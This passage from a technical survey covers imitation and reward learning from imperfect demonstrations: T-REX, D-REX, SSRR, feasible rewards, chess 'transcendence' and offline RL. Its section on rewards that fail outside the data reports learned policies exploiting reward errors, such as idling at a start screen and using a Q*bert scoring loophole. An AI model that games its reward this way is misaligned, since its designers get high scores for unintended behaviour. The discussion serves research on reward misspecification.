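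The features alone do not guarantee success, however, since T-REX received the same ones and earned only 90 on walker. But MinSubFI also assumes that less of each feature is better, whereas T-REX has to infer the weights from rankings, and the paper mentions no constraint on their signs. Cloning, GAIL and AIRL do not use the features at all. Syed and Schapire's highway experiment showed how much this information can help, because their algorithm drove equally well without an expert. Training a policy without demonstrations to minimise an equally weighted sum of the features would have separated the benefit of the features from that of subdominance. Syed and Schapire's method would also have been a natural baseline.

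The features also define the acceptability scores, so MinSubFI has the second advantage of training on nearly the same quantity that the scores measure. The learned-feature results partly address this objection, since that version scored well on features it had not trained on. But it needed labels showing which demonstrations were acceptable. If those labels came from the true return, as rankings in simulated tasks often do, this version had information that the other versions lacked.

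Light tuning may have affected the baselines too. Shah and colleagues used nearly the same settings for every method, which is fair in one sense but can disadvantage methods that need different settings. The amount of training is also unclear, because they list two million steps for the lander in their settings but mention nine million for online MinSubFI on the same task in their appendix. Extra training cannot explain the offline version's 268, but it might have helped the online version with the human recordings.

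No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. A 2024 workshop version reported the same general pattern for whole trajectories, and Shah and Ziebart's decision transformer applied subdominance to other robot recordings, but both come from members of the same team.

No one asked the players whether they would accept the learner's landings, either. Shah and colleagues list tasks with subjective and changing standards as future work. A direct test would be to show each player the learner's flights alongside their own and record which ones they reject. This could reveal acceptable landings that dominance misses, like the one at (2.5, 2.5) in the landing example. It could also identify policies like the learned-feature lander, which dominate many demonstrations but might satisfy few players.

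## Extrapolating from ranked or degraded demonstrations

MinSubFI is given a list of cost features for which lower values are better, whereas other methods must infer from comparisons what makes one demonstration better than another. A learner that correctly infers what makes landing A better than landing C may be able to improve those same qualities further and land better than A.

### Learning a reward from a ranking

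T-REX takes demonstrations in order from worst to best and fits a reward function that reproduces the order. A neural network gives each state a reward $r_\theta(s)$, and a trajectory's score is the sum, $R_\theta(\xi) = \sum_t r_\theta(s_t)$. Brown and colleagues train the network on pairs of trajectories with the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\xi_i \prec \xi_j} \log \frac{e^{R_\theta(\xi_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\xi_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\xi_j)}},$$

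where $\xi_i \prec \xi_j$ means that $\xi_j$ ranks higher. The fraction is the predicted probability that a judge prefers $\xi_j$, and it depends only on how far ahead $\xi_j$ is. If the scores are tied, the probability is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If $\xi_j$ leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

Suppose a judge ranks landing A above B and B above C, and the learned reward is −(2 × offset + roughness). The three landings then have rewards of −8, −10 and −18, which matches the ranking. The total loss is 0.127, nearly all of it from the narrow gap between A and B. Reinforcement learning then searches for the highest-reward landing the craft can manage, which has an offset of 0 and a roughness of 3. Its reward is −3, compared with −8 for A, although no landing in the ranking came close to it.

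Twelve recorded games make only 66 pairs of whole trajectories, so Brown and colleagues cut random snippets from each pair and gave each snippet its trajectory's rank. For most of the Atari games they tested, this produced 6,000 training pairs. Some of these pairs are labelled wrongly. If C ended with an excellent touchdown, for example, T-REX would still rank it below every snippet of A. For the Atari games, they also required the snippet from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the one from the worse trajectory, which favoured rewards that rise as a game progresses.

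The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the learned reward. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks and added a standard penalty on motor effort. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so their forward movement depended on the reward learned from the rankings.

The demonstrations in the main experiments came from partly trained policies, and the rankings came from the true return. On half-cheetah and hopper, T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. On ant, a four-legged robot, it did worse than the demonstrator when trained on the better of two sets of demonstrations. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, scoring 221 in Breakout against the best demonstration's 32, but scored zero in the eighth game, Hero. The game scores are the best of three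 training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the true score.

T-REX does not need a perfect ranking. On hopper, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In another test, the researchers ranked robot recordings by when the demonstrating policy had produced them during training, assuming that later attempts were better. The results were mostly comparable to those from true rankings.

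When trained on recordings of novice human players with true rankings, T-REX significantly outperformed the best human demonstration in three games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

### Making worse demonstrations with noise

Ranking takes effort, and many datasets contain recordings of similar quality that are hard to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a way to produce the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, makes worse versions of the demonstrations on purpose:

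1. Train a behavioural clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual action otherwise.
3. Rank every run above all the runs that had more noise.
4. Learn a reward from these rankings as T-REX does, and optimise it.

A feature that becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, and one that disappears is probably good. A feature that noise doesn't affect at all probably doesn't matter.

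Brown and colleagues also derived a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrations on average. Let $V^*$ be the best possible expected return under the true reward and $V_D$ the average return of the demonstrations. Let $e$ be the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\Delta_\Phi$ the largest difference between the optimal policy and the learner on any expected feature. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, the learner beats the demonstrations whenever

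$$V^* - V_D > \Delta_\Phi + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a constant error of $e$ adds up to $e/(1-\gamma)$ over time. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the learned reward overrates every state the learner visits and underrates every state the optimal policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 contributes 2 to the right-hand side.

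The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is far from optimal, because that leaves more room for error. But checking it in advance requires knowing the true reward and the optimal policy. The condition also depends on the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration or noisy run has visited.

A second result explains why rankings help. Each comparison rules out some reward functions, and a random comparison rules out about half of those that remain, so seven would eliminate about 99% of the candidates. Brown and colleagues concede that such random comparisons are not available in practice. Comparisons between noisy versions of one clone are especially narrow, because those versions all lie between the same clone and random behaviour.

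In the experiments, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On hopper it averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, although the adversarial method GAIL did better still with 2,700. On half-cheetah, it scored 973 after learning from a demonstration that scored 188. For the seven Atari games, Brown and colleagues also trained a policy on the simplest possible reward, one point for every moment of play:

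| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

Agents rewarded only for survival beat the best demonstration in three games, so a high D-REX score in those games is weak evidence that D-REX had learned what the demonstrator was trying to do. Scores in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and agents rewarded only for survival scored almost nothing in them. As with T-REX, the D-REX scores are the best of three training runs.

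### When noise does not make things worse

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play and that more noise makes the clone worse. Brown and colleagues found this to be nearly true on average in the nine tasks. Their own analysis also shows where it can fail. Suppose that exactly one of $n$ actions is best in each state, and that the clone picks it with probability $\beta$. With noise level $\epsilon$, the probability of a wrong action is

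$$(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The clone's error rate rises with noise only if $\beta$, its probability of picking the best action, is greater than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Suppose a lander has four possible engine commands. If its clone picks the best command 70% of the time, the error rate rises from 30% without noise to 52.5% at half noise and 75% when every action is random. If the clone picks the best command only 20% of the time, the error rate falls from 80% to 77.5% and then to 75%, and D-REX would rank these runs in exactly the wrong order. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming a large number of actions.

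A clone can also get stuck. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone that never varies its actions may wait forever. A little noise improves play in such cases, so Brown and colleagues kept a small amount in even the top-ranked Atari runs.

Adding noise can expose a demonstrator's random mistakes, but it makes consistent ones look like part of the goal. This is another problem for D-REX, which is meant to learn from mediocre demonstrators. Suppose a pilot always wastes fuel by hovering before landing. Noise disrupts the hovering, so the runs with the least noise hover the most. D-REX ranks these runs highest and may learn to reward hovering.

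Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, also object that the damage from noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that noisy runs may show only some kinds of bad behaviour. They tried more systematic ways of degrading a policy and found that the learned rewards matched the true reward at least as well as those from their earlier noise-based method.

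### Fitting how fast performance falls

That earlier method is self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), from Chen, Paleja and Gombolay's *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020). They objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They proved that, for three runs with the best and worst scores fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when the middle run's score is exactly halfway between them, whether that run had 50% noise or 1%. In practice, a reward network has to score many runs that share states, so it won't always place middle runs halfway, but the loss itself doesn't depend on how far apart the noise levels are.

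To see how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated control tasks and added increasing noise. The returns closely followed an S-shaped curve,

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level and the other four letters are constants that set the curve's height, steepness and position. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the assumption they attribute to D-REX. They had added the noise to policies trained to be optimal, however, so this is not direct evidence about the noisy clone of a poor demonstrator.

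SSRR first uses the adversarial method AIRL to get a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to this policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits the curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward function so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at its noise level:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R_\theta(\xi) - \sigma(\eta)\big)^2\right].$$

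The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward, but it cannot correct a consistent one. The rough reward comes from a model trained to score behaviour higher when it resembles the demonstrations, so it will probably fall as noise increases, even where the true return does not.

AIRL's reward is also unreliable for behaviour unlike that of its current policy. Chen and colleagues therefore added noise during AIRL training too, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. These were the results on three simulated robots:

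| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX return | SSRR return | D-REX correlation with true reward | SSRR correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The fitted curve explains only part of this improvement. On hopper, D-REX's correlation rose to 0.88 when Chen and colleagues gave it the runs from Noisy-AIRL, so most of the difference there came from better runs. On ant, using Noisy-AIRL's runs lowered D-REX's correlation to 0.20, and the curve mattered much more. For each method, Chen and colleagues also learned five rewards and trained the final policies on the one that correlated best with the true reward, a choice that someone with a real task could not make.

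They also taught a robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis, using five demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand. In ten successful strikes by the trained robot, the ball returned 32% faster on average than in the demonstrations, and its downward acceleration, the measure of spin, was 14% higher. About three quarters of the robot's strikes succeeded, compared with a fifth for the AIRL policy. This is a rare test on physical hardware, though with very few strikes.

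### Ruling out rewards without an optimal demonstrator

A demonstrator's distance from the optimum can also serve directly as a constraint. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask which reward functions remain possible if someone declares an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under reward $r$, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the declared limit for demonstrator $k$. The *feasible rewards* are those that satisfy

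$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

A demonstrator's actual shortfall may be smaller than the limit. To make the limits meaningful, the method fixes the scale of the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

The landing example shows how mediocre demonstrations can narrow down a trade-off. Suppose offset has weight $w$ and roughness has weight $1-w$, and the true weights are equal. A and B then each have a cost of 3, which exceeds the cost of the best reachable landing, 1.5, by 1.5. If someone declares a limit of 1.8 on this excess for both, A is compatible with any $w$ between 0.44 and 0.8, and B with any $w$ between 0.2 and 0.56. Only values of $w$ between 0.44 and 0.56 satisfy both.

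The declared limits have to be roughly right. With a limit of 3 for each landing, $w$ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and with a limit of 1.4, no weights would remain. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never exclude the true reward. Under that assumption, a new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged.

They measure the remaining error by how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under the worst reward still in the set. One theorem limits this error if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. With $d$ for how often the mixture visits each pair of state and action, $d^*$ for the same frequencies under the optimal policy, and $\epsilon$ for the mixture's average limit, the error is at most

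$$\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon.$$

Another theorem holds even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. It requires every badly wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's constraint. That demonstrator's limit must be almost exact under some correct reward, and switching from that reward to the wrong one must raise the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's. Many demonstrators with different weaknesses can therefore replace one expert, but only if someone knows fairly precisely how bad they are.

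Kim and colleagues also proved that maximum entropy and ranking methods can retain a fixed error on datasets where their own bound is as small as desired. They constructed particular datasets for the proof, which doesn't show how often such data occurs.

Many feasible rewards are useless, such as a constant reward, which satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the feasible reward that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

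They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy learning, it hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell to 0.002, compared with 0.330 for maximum entropy.

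A further experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made wrong calls to the others. After training on all five, the model scored the correct solution above a nearly correct one in 75% of comparisons. Averaged over training with one to five demonstrators, the rate was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A constant reward would have achieved 50%, so the reward learned with maximum entropy favored the demonstrators' errors.

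These experiments test whether the learned model recognises good behaviour. In the language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues deliberately did not go on to train a policy. They also left out a ranking method because, they say, it performed worse on the grid and needs strict rankings that their demonstrators did not have. They give no figures for it. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation set, which requires another way to measure performance.

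### Weighting demonstrations by confidence

Information about quality can also decide how much each demonstration counts in ordinary imitation. A clone, for example, can multiply the loss for demonstration $i$ by a confidence score $c_i$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i c_i \sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde\xi_i} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

With scores of 1 for A and B and 0 for C, a perfect clone lands like A half the time and like B the other half. Weighted feature matching would aim for (3, 3). Either way the expected total is 6, which is better than the unweighted average of 8 but twice the lowest total the lander can reach. Weighting gives the learner better behavior to copy but doesn't show it which changes would improve on that behavior.

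According to Chen and colleagues, a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues adds confidence scores to crowd-sourced recordings, but the scores can be inaccurate. Kim and colleagues report that in 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed learning the scores together with the policy.

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) consider demonstrations from robots with different bodies. A movement that is excellent for an arm with seven joints may be impossible for an arm with three, so they give each demonstration one score for quality and another for feasibility. To test feasibility, they train a model on random movements of the target robot to predict which action leads from one state to the next. The robot then tries to follow the demonstration in a simulator, and the feasibility score falls as its path drifts from the original.

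The second score, for optimality, uses the demonstration's return. Cao and Sadigh adjust it for the starting point, since a car that starts next to its goal gets a high return without driving particularly well. The method doesn't need the reward function, but someone has to supply the return of every trajectory, which is more information than a ranking contains. Cao and Sadigh report better policies than other methods in four simulated environments and in an obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot.

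A newer method tries to infer the scores from who supplied each demonstration. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators mix the same optimal behaviour with the same suboptimal behaviour, but in different, unknown proportions. They train a classifier to guess which demonstrator an action came from. If the guesses favour the more skilled demonstrators, the action is probably good. The method alternates between estimating each demonstrator's skill and scoring each action. It then uses the scores as a reward and keeps refining them as the learner practises.

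The recordings are enough to separate the two kinds of behaviour but not to identify the good one, so Pan and colleagues need an expert to label at least one action. In their simulated control tasks, the method outperformed its rivals even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal, and it came close to methods trained on the optimal part alone. But the model requires some optimal behaviour in the recordings, and there is none to find if every pilot's approach is mediocre in the same way.

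### What each method must be told

| Method | Information about quality | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | An approximate ranking of the demonstrations | One reward explains the ranking |
| D-REX | None | The clone is better than random, and noise makes it worse |
| SSRR | None | Noise lowers performance along an S-shaped curve |
| Feasible rewards (Kim and colleagues) | A limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, and a much worse baseline policy | The limits are true for one shared reward |
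| Feasibility and optimality scores (Cao and Sadigh) | The return of every trajectory | A higher return from the same start means a more useful demonstration |
| Inferred expertise (Pan and colleagues) | Who supplied each recording, and at least one expert label | Everyone mixes the same good and bad behaviour |

The methods also have practical requirements that the table does not list. T-REX can work from states alone, whereas D-REX and SSRR also need the recorded actions to train their first policy. All the methods that finish with reinforcement learning need a simulator or a real environment for that training.

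Methods that need no labels can still need human guidance about the task. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues found that a D-REX learner would sometimes sit at the start screen and collect small rewards indefinitely. They fixed this by adding four recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this gives the learner some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very risky situations.

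### Rewards that fail outside the data

At the start screen, the learner had drifted towards behaviour whose learned reward was too high. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors because it maximises the learned reward.

The ranking of A above B above C leaves plenty of room for errors in the reward. Three sets of weights reproduce it perfectly:

| Weights (offset, roughness) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Total ranking loss | Best landing under these weights |
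|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | 18 | 0.127 | (0, 3) |
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0.013 | Offset 0, any possible roughness |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.127 | Offset 0, as rough as possible |

The first and last rows have the same loss, but the first produces an excellent landing and the last a violent one. The middle row has the lowest loss, and it ignores roughness. This happens because A is rougher than B but ranks higher, so the ranking contains little evidence that roughness is bad. Adding a fourth landing at (2, 8), ranked below A, would rule out the last two rows, as would knowing that lower roughness is always better and always matters. Requiring only non-negative weights, as subdominance does, would rule out the last row but not the middle one.

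Automatic rankings, made by adding noise to a clone, may not show how much each feature matters relative to the other. Suppose that a clone lands at (3, 3) without noise, at (5, 5) with some noise and at (8, 8) with a lot, where higher values are worse. The weights (3, −1) give these landings costs of 6, 10 and 16, which is the right order even though the negative weight treats a worse second feature as an improvement. If noise makes both features worse at the same rate, the rankings can't determine their relative weights, and fitting a curve to the scores doesn't help.

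In Brown and colleagues' T-REX experiments, the reward learned for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner. The reward learned for Q\*bert extrapolated poorly, but the policy scored over 32,000 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game that allows almost unlimited points. Both Q\*bert policies count as successes because the game awards points for what they did. If the designers had wanted the game played as intended, the same policies would have been failures with the same high scores.

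Checking the learned reward against the true one would expose many of these errors, but reward learning is used when the true reward isn't available. A more practical safeguard is to keep correcting the reward during training. Pan and colleagues do this by retraining their scoring model on the learner's own behaviour, although they warn that maximising the scores can still lead a policy to concentrate on a few high-scoring actions. T-REX, D-REX and SSRR stop updating the reward before the final policy starts to train. This may partly explain why T-REX did so poorly on some of the tasks where Shah and colleagues compared it with MinSubFI.

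### One reward for standards that change

All the reward-learning methods here fit a single reward to every demonstration. If the pilots who flew landings A and B disagree about which landing was better, the T-REX loss on their contradictory labels is lowest when A and B have equal scores, which represents neither pilot's opinion. D-REX doesn't use the pilots' rankings, and its clone copies the mixture of both pilots' habits.

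Limits on each demonstrator's shortfall can be just as misleading, even when every limit is accurate. Suppose the pilots of A and B have their original weights, 0.9 on offset for A and 0.9 on roughness for B. Judged by its own pilot's weights, each landing falls 1.9 short of the best possible one. A limit of 1.9 on each shortfall allows an offset weight between 0.42 and 0.9 for A, and between 0.1 and 0.58 for B. Only offset weights from 0.42 to 0.58 satisfy both limits, and that range excludes both pilots' true weights.

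A learner that optimises a reward from this range will land at (3, 0) if the offset weight is below 0.5 and at (0, 3) if it is above. The pilot of A would prefer A to landing at (3, 0), and the pilot of B would prefer B to landing at (0, 3).

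## Averaging out errors and combining the best parts of demonstrations

A learner can sometimes do better than its demonstrators without a ranking or a list of cost features, because the demonstrators make different mistakes. Suppose three pilots have to choose between two engine commands, and each is right in 70% of situations, independently of the others. A majority vote is right if all three are right, which has probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so it is right 78.4% of the time. If all three are wrong in the same situations, the vote is right 70% of the time, like each pilot alone.

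### How a clone takes a vote

A behavioural clone trained on pooled recordings learns the average of the demonstrators' action probabilities. If $k$ demonstrators contribute equally in every state, this is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

A clone that draws its actions from this mixture can't beat the best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this for single decisions in *Transcendence*. The mixture's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A clone of the three pilots would be right 70% of the time.

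*Low-temperature sampling* raises each action's probability to the power $1/\tau$, where the temperature $\tau$ is below 1, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0.001, the most probable action is practically certain, so the clone does what the demonstrators did most often.

The gain depends on the kind of error. If each pilot has fixed blind spots covering 30% of situations, the clone follows the majority and is right 78.4% of the time. If each pilot knows the right command everywhere but slips at random 30% of the time, the right command is the most common one in every situation, and with enough data the clone always chooses it, even if all the recordings come from one pilot. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for a single demonstrator who acts optimally except for occasional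 random actions.

### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained language-model-style networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each network's training data contained only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input was the text of the moves and the result, without the players' ratings, a picture of the board or the rules. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

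At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games by the 1000-cap network and compared its low-temperature moves with its moves at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average probability of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%. The network also chose Stockfish's top move more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, which fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different places.

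Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest data produced no gain because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied less as the rating cap rose. This supports the explanation, but there were only three caps, and positions that common occur mainly in openings and endgames. In the middle of a game, nearly every position is unique, so a literal vote is impossible and the network has to generalise from similar positions. The experiment also doesn't separate disagreement between players from each player's own random slips.

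*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes an earlier case of the same effect. Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of players rated around 1100, had a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues controlled the errors directly. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about it. A language model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. About 20 experts agreed on the true answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones, so the true answer didn't need a majority to be the most common.

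Abreu and colleagues warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Trained systems may share even more of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces the error variance by about 15% when their errors correlate at 0.77, compared with 67% when their errors are independent.

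### Voting among satisficers

A satisficer's main shortfall is systematic. Suppose three pilots each correct their course until the offset falls to a limit they find acceptable, and then descend. If all three have a limit of 3, every recording shows a descent at an offset of 2.5. A low-temperature clone will descend there too, with fewer joystick slips but no better aligned. If the limits are instead 2, 3 and 5, two of the three pilots are still correcting at offsets between 3 and 5, but only one is still correcting between 2 and 3. The majority therefore stops correcting at 3, the middle limit, even though one pilot demonstrated a stricter one.

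The most common behaviour can even be among the worst. In the earlier example of a pilot who tried landings at random and kept the first with a total below 14, the accepted landings averaged about 9.7. But higher totals can occur in more ways, so totals just below 14 are the most common. A learner that chose the most frequent total would do worse than one that copied the pilot's whole range.

Voting works better when satisficers choose from the same list but differ in both search order and standards. Suppose three options are worth 10, 8 and 6, and equal numbers of people will accept anything above 5, above 7 or above 9. If everyone searches in a random order and takes the first acceptable option, the best option gets about 61% of the votes, because it is the only one that everyone accepts. If everyone accepts anything above 5, the three options get equal votes. So a learner can use differences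 in standards to identify better options, but only if some people reject the mediocre ones.

Differences between people can also help when most of the behaviour is bad. A vote would then usually favour the bad behaviour, but the method of Pan and colleagues can still work because it uses who performed each action rather than how often it occurs.

### Joining parts of different recordings

Voting chooses among the actions that people took in one situation. A learner can also combine the beginning of one demonstration with the end of another, which is called *stitching*. Landing C, for example, had a wild descent and an excellent touchdown, with costs of 11.5 and 0.5 at equal weights. Suppose that A's total cost of 6 splits evenly between the two stages, and that both flights pass through the same state just above the pad. A learner that descends like A and touches down like C then has a total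 cost of 3.5, which is lower than that of any demonstration.

A clone trained on A and C has no tendency to find this combination, because it chooses each descent and each touchdown half the time. It sometimes achieves a cost of 3.5, but it is just as likely to combine C's descent with A's touchdown, for a cost of 14.5. Its average cost is 9, the same as the average of the two recordings.

*Offline reinforcement learning* finds the combination by working backwards from recorded rewards or costs, without acting in the environment. From C's recording, the learner calculates that the state above the pad can lead to a touchdown costing only 0.5. It then adds 0.5, instead of A's touchdown cost of 3, to the cost of A's descent. This works only if the two flights share a state or have states that the learner treats as similar.

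This matters most in long tasks, where a complete good demonstration is unlikely. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline reinforcement learning to scheduling, explains that under random choice, the probability of recording one particular sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. With four possible commands at each of 20 steps, the probability is about one in a trillion. Useful individual steps are much more common, but if the recordings never contain the right action near some state, the learner has no evidence that that action is worth taking.

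Methods that imitate whole sequences are less reliable at combining parts of different demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a decision transformer learns from the sequences in its data and may not produce new combinations of their parts. The decision transformer that Shah and Ziebart trained on subdominance has the same weakness. Passing the values backwards through the demonstrations might let it make more use of their good parts.

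### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two theoretically. They analysed a cautious form of offline learning that lowers its estimate of an action's value when the data contains few examples of it. Let $C^*$ be the highest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the data does. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $H$ the effective length of the task and $N$ the number of recorded steps, and suppose that a trajectory earns at most 1 in total. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall from the optimum is at most

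$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \ \text{ for cloning,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N} \ \text{ for offline learning.}$$

More data shrinks both terms for offline learning, but only the second for cloning. The first term for cloning measures how far the demonstrator is from optimal, and even a perfect clone keeps that shortfall. If the data comes from an optimal demonstrator, $C^*$ is 1 and this first term disappears. No method can then improve on cloning's worst-case bound by more than logarithmic factors without further assumptions about the task.

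Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning can outperform behavioral cloning even with nearly optimal data if only a few states are *critical*, meaning that few actions work well in them. In a landing task, for example, many engine commands are good enough high above the pad, and rewards help the learner identify them quickly. A clone has to reproduce the demonstrator's choices everywhere, including where they hardly matter. The two methods perform about equally well just above the ground, where precision is essential.

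Noisy recordings can also help offline learning, because they include mistakes and recoveries. On simulated manipulation tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave each method the same amount of data, either from a scripted expert or from a noisy version of it that often failed. These are the success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline learning, expert data | Offline learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
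| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The results of offline learning and cloning were closer with human demonstrations. On four tasks with a simulated hand, offline learning did better at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), cloning did better at opening a door (86.3% against 79.1%), the two were about equal at manipulating a pen, and both failed completely at moving an object. Offline learning also needed careful tuning, without which it often did no better than cloning.

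In these comparisons, offline learning gets a reward for every step, which ordinary demonstrations don't include. In the manipulation tasks, the reward records whether the robot succeeded. That would often be too coarse for satisficers. If every accepted landing earns 1, then A, B and C all earn the same, even though C touched down gently and A roughly. Scoring the two stages separately requires measuring offset and roughness and deciding how to weigh them, which brings back the problem of designing a reward that imitation was meant to avoid.

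### Following the best expert in each state

If the demonstrators are available during training, a learner can use them to estimate which one would do best from its current state. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) studied the policy that, in each state, follows the demonstrator with the highest expected return from there. They proved this policy is at least as good as every demonstrator from every starting state.

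Suppose that expert $k$ has the lowest expected remaining cost. After taking $k$'s action, the learner can continue with $k$ or switch to an expert whose expected remaining cost is now lower. It switches only when this lowers the expected cost, so its expected cost is never higher than if it had followed $k$ throughout. With A and C, the learner starts with A, whose expected cost is 6 against C's 12, and switches to C for the touchdown, which reduces the expected cost to 3.5.

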